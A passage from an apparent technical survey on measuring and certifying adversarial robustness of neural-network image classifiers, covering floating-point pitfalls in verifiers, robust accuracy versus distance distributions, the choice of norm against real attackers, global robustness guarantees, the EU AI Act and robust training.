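The loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the data. The images have 3,072 values, and the rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector. That length is large compared with the radius. A network with the same architecture, used on handwritten characters, lost less than one percentage point. There was no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but the method couldn't certify any images in 16-bit arithmetic.

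Each certificate took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, took at least 92 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Its certified share on CIFAR-10 fell from 41% to 3% when Murray included 32-bit rounding, even though the calculation left out some of the errors. Murray checked the mathematics of the new method with the Rocq proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it.

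A network can also avoid rounding errors by design. If all its activations are multiples of one step size and all its weights are multiples of another, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. The program can then round each computed sum to the nearest multiple of that product, which removes any error smaller than half of it. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, but it restricts the choice of network. They also noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training much less for these networks than for other networks.

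The simplest defence is a safety margin, such as proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. This barely reduces the claimed radius, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing unless someone has bounded the rounding error. On the example network with the extra unit, no margin would be large enough, because the deployed prediction is already wrong at the origin.

### Do ordinary networks fail like this?

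Researchers designed many of the networks or inputs behind these failures to cause them, which leaves open whether the failures matter for a network trained in the usual way. Murray tested this on the same MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using an exact-arithmetic certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. A search found false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii in the table, attacks on ordinary image files found none.

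Murray then added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still classed 9,549 test images as robust at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, an attack found an image within the radius that changed the deployed network's prediction. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certificates there.

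The reply is therefore reasonable for rounding errors in a network from a trusted source that runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Jia and Rinard fooled an exact verifier on networks with ordinary weights, but only by choosing images for which the decision boundary almost touched the edge of the ball. For most images, the resulting error in ε* would be tiny compared with the usual gap between attacks and proofs. The reply is less reassuring at lower precision. When Murray ran the unmodified networks in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009, several per cent of the radii in the table.

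The reply fails when the network comes from someone who might benefit from a false certificate. It also doesn't cover verifier bugs. The bug that VeriStress-GT exposed needed no unusual weights, and Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports of occasional wrong answers from Reluplex and MIPVerify on large benchmarks. A second verifier or a proof checker is the better protection against such bugs.

Jia and Rinard also recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results apply to. For a published lower bound, this means giving the numeric precision, software library, hardware and batch size along with the distance.

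## Measuring robustness over a whole test set

A claim about a classifier usually covers many inputs, each with its own minimal distance. One summary of a test set is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that withstand every change up to a fixed radius. The other is the distribution of ε* over the inputs, which Bosman and colleagues call a robustness distribution.

### From distances to robust accuracy

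Suppose the test set for the example network has five inputs, all with true class A. The last column gives the exact ℓ∞ distances.

| Input | Prediction | ε* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | A | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | A | 0.333 |
| (0, 1.2) | A | 0.2 |
| (1.5, 0) | B (wrong) | – |

At a radius of 0.5, only (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) stay in class A under every allowed change, so robust accuracy is 40%. At 0.25 it is 60%, and at radius zero it equals the ordinary accuracy, 80%.

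Let F(ε) be the share of correctly classified inputs whose distance is at most ε. This function is the cumulative distribution of ε*. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, show that robust accuracy is 1 − F(ε) if we count only correctly classified inputs. For the whole test set, we multiply by the ordinary accuracy:

robust accuracy at ε = accuracy × (1 − F(ε)).

In the example, F(0.5) is one half, and 0.8 × 0.5 gives 40% again.

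Robust accuracy at any radius can be computed from the minimal adversarial distances of all the test inputs. Robust accuracy measured at a single radius shows only what fraction of those distances exceed it. For example, if robust accuracy on five inputs is 40% at radius 0.5, two of the inputs have distances above 0.5, but those distances could be 0.6 and 1, or 5 and 50.

A distribution that leaves out misclassified inputs can make an inaccurate classifier look better than it is. One MNIST network in the study by Bosman and colleagues had a test accuracy of 75.7%, so its distribution omits about a quarter of the images. Reports of distances should therefore also give the ordinary accuracy.

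### What a single radius hides

Bosman and colleagues object that robust accuracy requires someone to choose an acceptable radius in advance, perhaps without the knowledge to do so. Robust accuracy also counts an input that fails at a tiny change the same as one that fails just inside the radius. To show how much the choice of radius can matter, the table gives the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of two of their MNIST networks on correctly classified training images.

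| Network | Radius 0.012 | Radius 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

The ranking reverses, so the two curves must cross between these radii. A test at the crossing point would give about the same robust accuracy for both networks. It would not show that relu_4_1024 has more very fragile images but a much larger average distance, 0.073 compared with 0.042.

A radius can also be too large to distinguish between networks. Siedel and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture. One had ordinary training, while the other also trained on randomly altered and noisy images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (0.031), a common choice for CIFAR-10, their robust accuracies under PGD were 0% and 1.4%. But the average distance found by attacks was about twice as large for the second classifier, at 0.0102 compared with 0.0052. Both averages are far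 below 0.031, so attacks at that radius succeeded on almost every image.

### Why a fixed radius is still useful

Testing at a fixed radius takes much less computation than finding each input's distance. Bosman and colleagues used about 8,100 processor-core hours to estimate 2,301 distances for 12 MNIST networks, or 3.5 core hours per distance. Each distance needed about 12 verifier queries on average. A fixed-radius test needs at most one exact query per input, and none if an attack succeeds or a fast relaxation finds a proof. It also avoids most of the slow queries just below and above ε*, which a search for the distance has to make.

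Results at a fixed radius are also easier to compare, since two groups can compare their robust accuracies directly if they use the same test images, norm, radius and attack. Leaderboards and verification competitions depend on such conventions. If a requirement specifies a radius, for instance because a sensor's error never exceeds 2/255, robust accuracy at that radius is the relevant measure.

Comparing certified robust accuracy also requires using the same verifier. A network's true robustness doesn't depend on the verifier, but Maleki and colleagues point out that a network trained to do well under one kind of bound can have a lower certified robust accuracy under another.

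### Reporting an interval

For most networks, neither attacks nor verifiers settle every input. An evaluation at a fixed radius can combine them as follows:

1. Choose the test inputs, norm and radius in advance. Run the classifier on the unaltered inputs, and count every misclassified one as not robust.
2. Attack the remaining inputs, preferably with several attacks. AutoAttack, the standard suite, is a reasonable start. Count every input for which an attack succeeds as not robust.
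3. Run a fast verifier on the inputs that survive, and count the certified ones as robust.
4. Run a slower, exact verifier on the rest, with a time limit. It may find a proof or an adversarial example that the attacks missed.
5. Count the inputs that are still undecided, and list timeouts separately from memory errors and answers of "unknown".

Maleki and colleagues explain that the true robust accuracy lies between the share of test inputs certified as robust and the share that no attack has broken. Here is an invented example with 100 test inputs.

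| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 8 |
| Attack succeeded | 30 |
| Certified | 50 |
| Undecided | 12 |

At least 50 of the 100 inputs are robust, and at most 50 + 12 = 62 are, so robust accuracy is between 50% and 62%. Attacks alone would give 62%, and verifiers alone would give 50%. Both are correct bounds, but robust accuracy equals one of them only if the 12 undecided inputs are all robust or all non-robust.

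Leaving out the undecided inputs gives 50 out of 88, or 57%, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It would be a fair estimate only if the undecided inputs were like the others, and they usually aren't, because verification is hardest when the minimal distance is close to the radius.

An undecided input may or may not be robust. If an evaluation of the example network used only linear relaxation and PGD without random starts, it would leave the origin undecided both at a radius of 0.85, where the origin is robust, and at 1.5, where it is not.

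Counting timeouts separately from "unknown" results helps a reader judge whether more computing time would narrow the interval. An exact verifier that timed out may finish with a longer limit, but a fast relaxation that returned "unknown" will return the same answer however much time it is given, so those inputs need a different method.

The interval from 50% to 62% applies to these 100 inputs. If they are a random sample and the claim also covers new inputs, sampling error widens the interval. With the usual 95% margins, the lower end falls to about 40% and the upper end rises to about 72%. Testing more inputs reduces this extra width, while better attacks and proofs reduce the original 12 points.

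### Finding a distance for every input

To get the whole distribution, Bosman and colleagues searched for the largest safe radius of each input. They used k-binary search, which runs k verifier queries at once. Ordinary bisection runs only one at a time, so a single difficult query can hold up the search until that query times out.

The grid had 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. With k = 2, the search starts with queries at 0.133 and 0.267, which divide the range into thirds. If the verifier finds an adversarial example within 0.133, the same example lies within 0.267, so the search cancels the query at 0.267. If the verifier proves safety at 0.267, the search cancels the query at 0.133. When an answer doesn't settle the other query, that query continues, and the search starts a new one in the middle of the remaining range.

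Each query had a limit of one processor-core hour. If timeouts or memory errors left some radii undecided, Bosman and colleagues recorded the largest radius known to be safe, which is still a lower bound on ε*. The table shows the average search for one training image.

| Queries at once | Queries in total | Processor-core hours | Hours of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
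| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Running two queries at once (k = 2) reduced the waiting time by 31% compared with ordinary bisection (k = 1) and used 25% more computation. Every value of k gave the same distances. Some of the time saved may have come from fewer memory failures, because 39% of the queries ran out of memory when k was 1, compared with about 1% when k was 2.

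The 12 networks were standard networks from the verification literature, and none had been adversarially trained. For each network, Bosman and colleagues used the first 100 images from the MNIST training set and the first 100 from the test set, leaving out those the network misclassified. With k = 2, timeouts and errors widened the gap between the bounds for only 61 of the 2,301 distances.

The distributions of distances on training and test images did not differ significantly for any network, which suggests that a network is about as robust on new images as on those it learned from. But with about 100 images in each group, the statistical test finds a significant difference only when the two cumulative curves are at least about 19 percentage points apart at some point. The average distance was smaller on the test images for ten networks and equal for the other two. The networks may therefore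 be slightly less robust on new images, or these test images may have been slightly harder for all of them.

Distances for the same image were only moderately correlated across networks. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that both networks put the images in the same order of robustness. Testing two networks on the same images therefore makes the comparison somewhat less noisy, but the most fragile images for one network may be fairly robust for another.

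The choice of images also affects the distribution. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that robustness distributions on MNIST usually differed significantly between classes. A sample with too many images of a robust digit would make the network look more robust than it is, and a curve for all classes combined can hide one fragile class.

### Is the distribution log-normal?

For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most distances are modest and a few are much larger. If this held generally, two numbers would describe a network's distribution, and a small sample would be enough to estimate them.

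The evidence came from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. For 11 networks, the gap between the data and a log-normal curve was small enough to be due to chance. A sample of about 100 images is too small to reveal small departures from the curve, so this result doesn't prove that the distribution is log-normal.

When Bosman and colleagues tried a further 400 training images on five of the networks, the test rejected the log-normal distribution. They argue that the test is too strict for large samples, especially when distances are limited to values on a grid. A simpler explanation is that departures from the log-normal distribution were detectable in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. The curves still looked very similar, so the distribution may be a good but inexact approximation.

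Kielhöfer's 2024 thesis, *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, challenged the log-normal finding as reported in a 2023 workshop paper that preceded the journal version by two years. The thesis used about 1,000 test images for each of three networks to estimate the 5% quantile, the distance that 95% of correctly classified images exceed.

Kielhöfer first computed a reference 95% confidence interval from all the images, without assuming any particular distribution. Kielhöfer then computed an interval from only about 30 images, assuming a log-normal distribution, and repeated this 100 times with different images for each network. These intervals overlapped the reference interval 95, 81 and 86 times for the three networks. If the log-normal assumption were correct and both methods worked as intended, nearly all of them should have overlapped.

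Kielhöfer concluded that the distributions are close to log-normal but not exactly so. Part of the failure may come from the method, because some of its intervals were only 0.0001 to 0.0004 wide after so few images. The direction of the error matters more for safety, because the log-normal method tended to overestimate the distances of the most fragile images. Its average interval lay higher than the reference for all three networks. But it was far faster, averaging 30 to 62 hours of verification per estimate, compared with 4,000 to 10,800 hours for the reference.

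Kielhöfer and colleagues later returned to the log-normal assumption with a standard formula for the interval. They call the 5% quantile the "robustness margin", which is unrelated to the difference between two scores. With the log-normal formula, about 100 images were enough to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, compared with at least 200 without it. They also judged the formula accurate, but their check was lenient because it required only that a range covering nearly all of 1,000 repeated intervals overlap the reference.

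The method without the assumption starts by sorting the distances of n correctly classified inputs from smallest to largest. The number of inputs below the true 5% quantile follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that shows heads 5% of the time. For n = 100, the interval from the second-smallest to the eleventh-smallest distance contains the quantile with about 95% probability. If only bounds on the distances are available, the interval can run from the second-smallest lower bound to the eleventh-smallest upper bound.

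A quantile also has an advantage over the mean because a few very robust inputs can raise the mean even if many others are fragile. For a claim about the most fragile inputs, the interval that doesn't assume a log-normal distribution is safer, although it needs more images.

### Networks too large for exact distances

Bosman and colleagues then tried larger networks, including some for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a set of photographs of German road signs. For these two datasets they ran α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor, with a limit of one hour per query. The table shows some of the results on test images, including those for two MNIST networks that they tested with k-binary search on ordinary processors, as before. An image counts as "unsolved" if the verifier answered no query about it. The third column gives the share of images for which timeouts or memory errors widened the gap between the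 bounds. The last column gives the average gap for the images that the verifier could solve.

| Network | Unsolved | Gap widened | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST relu_4_1024, ordinary training | 0% | 19% | 0.003 |
| MNIST relu_4_1024, trained with PGD | 0% | 31% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, ordinary training | 22% | 39% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, trained with PGD | 47% | 51% | 0.046 |
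| GTSRB convolutional, ordinary training | 0% | 85% | 0.016 |
| GTSRB convolutional, trained with PGD | 0% | 100% | 0.048 |

For the last network, the average gap was larger than 8/255, the radius used in its adversarial training. Bosman and colleagues concluded that complete verification took too much computation to give reliable distributions for the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks. They used old graphics cards with 11 gigabytes of memory, so newer hardware and verifiers should do better. But a distribution needs answers close to ε* for every image, so it will still be harder to obtain than robust accuracy at one small radius.

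The log-normal pattern also became less regular, with most of the adversarially trained networks and several of the ordinarily trained ones not following it. But the gaps in the table are so large that it is hard to tell whether the true distances follow a different distribution or the verifier's failures distorted the measured one.

Attacks are an alternative for larger networks. In a follow-up study, Berger, Eberhardt and colleagues used them to find upper bounds on robustness distributions. The code and networks are in ADA-research's *Robustness-Estimation-Experiments*. The resulting curves can only overestimate robust accuracy, and the error may be slight on small networks. For instance, the distances found by Marro and Lombardi's attacks were on average only 2% to 4% larger than the exact distances.

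With a lower and an upper bound for every input, we can draw two curves. At each radius ε, the lower curve shows the share of inputs with a certified distance of at least ε. The upper curve shows the share of inputs that are classified correctly and for which no attack has found an adversarial change of size ε or smaller. The true robust accuracy lies between the curves, so the plot gives an interval like the one in the invented example at every radius.

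### Estimating distances with a standard toolbox

To find out whether existing software could measure distances, Siedel and colleagues tested the attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox on CIFAR-10. They used the two classifiers described above and an adversarially trained one.

Many of the attacks overshot, not only the versions of PGD that used their whole budget. The toolbox's version of DeepFool gave distances that varied widely and were often large in ℓ∞. The toolbox's "Empirical Robustness" metric is supposed to stop an attack early and measure the distance, but it worked only with a repeated version of FGSM, and the distances were still larger than those of the best attacks.

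Their own procedure, PGD with an early stop, did better. They paired it with HopSkipJump in ℓ∞, Carlini and Wagner's attack in ℓ2 and ElasticNet in ℓ1. The second attack was worth including in every norm, although Carlini and Wagner's took about 40 times as long as the PGD procedure on the ordinary classifier. In ℓ1, ElasticNet found smaller changes for almost every image.

On the adversarially trained classifier, both attacks failed for 4% of the 500 images. Siedel and colleagues assigned these images the largest distance found for any other image, which keeps them in the average. But their true distances could be larger, so neither the assigned distances nor the average over all the images is guaranteed to be an upper bound. The median stays finite even if we treat the missing distances as infinite, and it is still an upper bound on the true median.

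For lower bounds, they used CLEVER, which estimates the steepest slope near an input from random samples. A true lower bound can never exceed the distance found by an attack. The table shows how often the resulting estimate exceeded that distance for the ordinary classifier in ℓ2, where the average attack distance was 0.146.

| Random points per rival class | Hours for 500 images | Average CLEVER score | Score above the attack's distance |
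|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.117 | 37% |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.100 | 26% |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 0.099 | 20% |
| 512,000 | 18.6 | 0.090 | 15% |

More sampling helped, but even with the largest number of points, which was also the number used in the original CLEVER experiments, the score was too high for about one image in seven. The real share of errors may be higher, because the attack's distance can be larger than ε*, and a score between the two would be wrong but not counted as an error.

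CLEVER did worst in ℓ∞ on the classifier trained with random alterations and noise. With the largest sample, the scores were too high for 54% of the images, and the average score was 0.0128, while the average attack distance was 0.0102. Siedel and colleagues suggest that training on random noise may have made the classifier behave well at random points, which are the only points CLEVER samples, without removing steep slopes elsewhere.

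The averages alone would have exposed the problem in this case, but not on the ordinary classifier in ℓ2, where the average score of 0.090 looks plausible beside an average distance of 0.146. Only a per-image comparison shows that 15% of the scores were wrong. The same check is possible in any evaluation that saves both bounds for every input. If a supposed lower bound is larger than the size of a known adversarial change, at least one of the two results is wrong. Running the deployed classifier on the saved adversarial input shows whether the attack's result holds.

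## What a distance in a chosen norm says about real attackers

Even an exact value of ε*(x) covers only changes to x that are small in the chosen norm. Many real attackers can make other changes, so they may still easily fool a classifier with a large ε*(x).

### What real attackers are free to do

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) raised this objection against well over fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of them assumed that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real systems whose attackers face such a limit, and sorted attackers by what their input has to achieve.

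| Constraint on the attacker's input | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell it from the original | none found |
| It keeps the original's content | a pirated stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| It arouses no suspicion | a disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| It delivers a payload | spam or malware |
| None | a stolen phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face |

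Only the first constraint resembles a norm ball. People watching the pirated stream don't mind heavy cropping. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Where a small change would work, there is often an easier attack. Many papers use the example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

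Norms are also a poor guide to what people notice, because a perturbation with a large norm can leave an image looking unchanged. Suppose an image contains a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and two wide, on a black background. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but it turns 20 black pixels white and 20 white pixels black. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, the largest possible, and its ℓ2 size is √40, or about 6.3, more than twice that of adding 0.1 to every pixel.

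At some of the radii that papers use, a perturbed image can look different from the original. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images all equally far from a reference photograph in ℓ2, but some look far more different from it than others. They accept that small enough changes are invisible.

An attacker may not need to change anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes for a mistake. In the five-input test set for the example network, (1.5, 0) is an input that the network misclassifies without any change. Many defences increase the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier. If attackers can choose which input to start from, the smallest distance in the test set matters more than the average.

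### The case for norm balls

The best argument for using a norm ball is that it tests whether a classifier is correct, even if no attacker exists. If every image within 2/255 of a cat photograph still shows a cat, a reliable classifier should label them all "cat". One human label then covers infinitely many images, which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation. A norm ball also has an exact definition, so an attack and a proof can bound the same minimal distance, which isn't possible for a condition like "arouses no suspicion".

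This argument requires a radius small enough that the true class can't change. A large ball around a handwritten 3 may contain an 8, and a classifier that labelled both "3" would be wrong.

Even at a suitable radius, passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A tiny adversarial change proves that the classifier makes a mistake no person would make, while a large certified distance rules out only mistakes of that kind. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with an adversarially trained MNIST network that nobody had yet broken at its intended ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. An attack that could change background pixels by any amount reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. The digits stayed readable in both cases.

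The two sides would therefore accept different evidence that a larger ε* is worth having. Gilmer and colleagues ask for a real system, a realistic account of its attackers, and a justification for any loss of ordinary accuracy. They praise a spam filter designed to withstand deliberate misspellings, because spammers were then using them. Someone who defends norm balls as a simplified research problem would look mainly for evidence that solutions also work against other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best solutions did not seem to.

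Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper and argued that the trade-off depends on the conditions of use, including how often an attacker is present. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 46 points under attack. It is worth using if attacks make up more than 4/(4 + 46) = 8% of inputs. For one real defence, the threshold was 7.1%. That calculation used a ten-step attack, so the threshold could be higher against a stronger one.

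### Matching the measure to the change

The ℓ∞ norm suits small changes to every input, such as sensor noise. If the example network's two inputs came from sensors accurate to within 0.9, no combination of sensor errors could change the prediction at the origin, because ε* = 1 there.

The ℓ0 measure suits dead pixels or specks of dirt on a lens, which change a few values by any amount. The ℓ0 distance depends heavily on the limits placed on the inputs. Without limits, the example network's ℓ0 distance at the origin is 1. If both inputs must stay between −1 and 1, changing either one alone leaves a margin of at least 0.5, so the distance rises to 2, which is attained at (1, 1).

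Linear relaxation can prove the first part of that result. If only one input changes, each ReLU input z lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so each output is at most 0.25·(z + 1.5). The two outputs then add up to at most 0.5·x1 + 0.5, and the margin is at least

1 + 0.5·x1 − (0.5·x1 + 0.5) = 0.5.

An image has far more combinations to cover, with about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 784. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that handles many of these choices at once. It computes a linear lower bound on the margin and subtracts the effects of the few pixels that could lower it most. If the result isn't positive, the verifier splits the problem according to which pixels change. It can require one pixel to be among those changed, or use overlapping groups of pixels that together contain every combination. A mixed-integer solver checks any single combination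 that remains undecided.

FocusBranch verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidates, or 87.8%, at budgets of three to six pixels. A candidate is an image with no known adversarial example within the budget, so this percentage is higher than the certified robust accuracy. The table shows shares of all images, including misclassified ones, for the 11 networks that Deng and colleagues tested at every budget, using 100 images per network.

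| Pixels changed | Not broken by a known attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 77% | 76% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% |
| 6 | 59% | 33% |

The two bounds are equal at three pixels but 25 percentage points apart at six. These results are for small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with the verifier given 30 minutes per image. For colour images, an ℓ0 budget should also specify whether it counts pixels or colour values, because three pixels contain nine values and some attacks count values instead of pixels.

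For rotations, shifts and changes in brightness, a more natural distance is the size of the transformation, such as the angle of rotation. Shifts of up to three whole pixels in each direction produce 49 images, so running the classifier on all of them gives an exact answer. Rotation angles are continuous, so testing a sample of them can find an adversarial rotation, but ruling one out requires a proof that also covers the angles in between.

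Pixel values in ordinary image files are multiples of 1/255, which can make a lower bound stronger. If a verifier proves that no ℓ∞ change of up to 1.2/255 flips the prediction, any image file that flips it must be at least 2/255 away, because distances between image files are also multiples of 1/255. The same reasoning would make the lower and upper bounds equal for the example network if its inputs could only be multiples of 0.5. Linear relaxation certifies 0.70 at the origin, so the nearest adversarial example would be at least 1 away, and the adversarial example (1, 1) is at exactly that distance.

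Text is discrete too, but adding 0.01 to a word has no meaning. A distance can instead count changed characters or words, with a list of permitted replacements. If each word of a 20-word email has ten possible misspellings, there are 19,201 versions with at most two words misspelled, and a computer can test them all. About 1.6 billion versions have exactly five misspelled words. The result applies only to the listed replacements, but a spammer can rewrite the whole message.

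### Inputs outside the test set

A certificate for one input doesn't cover the next one a user submits. We can't require a minimum distance for all inputs, because every classifier that predicts more than one class has inputs right beside its decision boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, therefore fix the permitted change and ask how large the margin must be to guarantee that this change can't flip the prediction.

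On the example network, the margin changes by at most 1.5 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so every input with a margin above 0.75 is safe at a radius of 0.5. No lower threshold would work, because (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of exactly 0.75 and a change of 0.5 in each coordinate takes it to the boundary at (1, 1). This result covers inputs nobody has tested, but it is weaker at individual inputs. At the origin, it guarantees a radius of only 0.67, the same radius the exact Lipschitz constant gives.

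Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, computes upper and lower bounds on this threshold, which is a margin rather than a radius. If an attack flips an input, that input's margin is a lower bound on the threshold. If a proof shows that no input with a margin above some value can be flipped, that value is an upper bound. The roles are reversed for ε*, which attacks bound from above and proofs from below. VHAGaR supports ℓ∞ changes and six other kinds, including brightness, shifts and blacked-out patches.

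The mixed-integer program has to contain the network twice, once for the unknown input and once for its altered version. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between VHAGaR's bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for the older verifier Marabou. One test was whether a black 3-by-3 square at the centre of a digit could turn a "2" into a "3". VHAGaR found the exact threshold, while sampling gave a lower bound only about a third as high. But VHAGaR considers every possible image, including meaningless noise, so the threshold may be higher than realistic images require.

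Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, instead give a statistical guarantee for inputs that resemble the sampled data:

1. Draw a large random sample of inputs.
2. Measure each input's distance and the classifier's confidence, here the softmax probability of the predicted class.
3. For any chosen confidence level, report the smallest distance among the sampled inputs that are at least that confident.

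Blohm and colleagues used 989,534 images in their tests with PGD. With at least 99% probability, fewer than 1% of new inputs at or above the chosen confidence level have a measured distance below the reported one. This holds for every confidence level that enough of the sample reaches. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because the argument uses only each input's distance and confidence. The researchers could therefore test a network with over nine million parameters, and each run took about 39 minutes after ordinary training.

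However, this guarantee covers only what PGD will find on new inputs, and a better attack may find smaller changes. Blohm and colleagues also used a verifier, whose lower bounds make the guarantee apply to the true distances. They needed 31,635 images for a weaker guarantee, in which the share of exceptions is below 5%.

The experiments imitated new data by adding random noise to validation images. In 211 of 230 runs, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. Some of the 19 failures may have occurred because the noisy images differed from the test images. A real attacker could cause a much larger difference by searching for the rare exceptions.

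### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address "where appropriate", but specifies no norm, radius or minimum robust accuracy. Providers must declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare robustness metrics. They may achieve robustness partly through backup or fail-safe plans, which don't change ε*.

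Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Siedel and colleagues proposed the minimal distance as one such measure. They also argued that resistance to adversarial inputs falls under both the robustness and the cybersecurity requirements.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed the rules to these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A system that meets the EU's published standards is presumed to comply with the matching requirements, but by October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared.

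The standard on accuracy and robustness is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body, dates the draft January 2027. For now, a provider who relies on a measured ε* has to justify the choice of norm and radius based on the system's circumstances and risks.

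## Training classifiers to have larger or more easily proved distances

All the methods so far measure an already trained network. Training can move the decision boundary further from the inputs or make the distances easier to prove. A change to the weights can help with one of these goals while hurting the other.

### Two training objectives

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss on labelled examples. Robust training tries to lower the average worst-case loss within a chosen radius ε. If g_j is the margin of the correct class over a rival class j, the usual cross-entropy loss is

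loss = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−g_j)),

so larger margins mean a lower loss. Finding the worst case exactly is as hard as exact verification, and training would have to do it many times for every example. Attacks and relaxations provide substitutes:

- Adversarial training minimises the average of ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−g_j(x + δ))), where δ is the change that an attack found.
- Certified training minimises the average of ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−l_j)), where l_j is a proved lower bound on g_j for every change within the radius.

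The first underestimates the worst-case loss, and the second overestimates it.

Adversarial training usually runs a few steps of PGD against the current network on each batch, then updates the weights to lower the loss at the attacked inputs. Certified training passes an interval around each input through the network and updates the weights to raise the resulting lower bounds on the margins.

### Training one weight of the example network

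Suppose we train only the weight a of x1 in the example network's score for class A. Its current value is 0.5. The only training example is the origin, whose true class is A, and the ℓ∞ radius is 1.

| Source of the margin | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD without random starts, at (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| True worst case, at (1, 1) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.75 | 1.14 |
| Intervals | −2.5 | 2.58 |

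Training with the weak attack is harmful here. The margin at (−1, 0) is 1 − a, so training on that point lowers a. This reduces the margin at (1, 1), which is a − 0.5. PGD with random starts would find (1, 1), and training would then raise a until the two margins were equal, at a = 0.75.

When a ≥ 0, the interval bound at this radius is −2 − a, so certified training lowers a to 0. The table shows the ℓ∞ distances from the origin for each value of a.

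| Weight a | True distance | Certified by linear relaxation | Certified by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interval training) | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (original) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 (training on a strong attack) | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Adversarial training with a strong attack increases the true distance by a fifth but slightly reduces the distance that intervals can certify. Interval training does the opposite. It also changes predictions on unperturbed inputs. For example, the original network assigns (−3, 0) to class B, but the network with a = 0 assigns it to class A. If B is correct, this change introduces an error.

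### The same trade-off in image classifiers

Adversarial training increases real distances. Carlini and colleagues proved this for a small network in 2017, and Bosman and colleagues measured significantly larger distances for every fully connected network they retrained. Verifying the networks generally took more computation after retraining.

The adversarial loss depends only on the network's outputs at particular points, so it doesn't discourage unstable ReLUs or large weights whose effects cancel, both of which make relaxations loose. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured the result on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, an adversarially trained network withstood AutoAttack on 73.3% of test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. At 8/255, the figures were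 41.6% and 0%.

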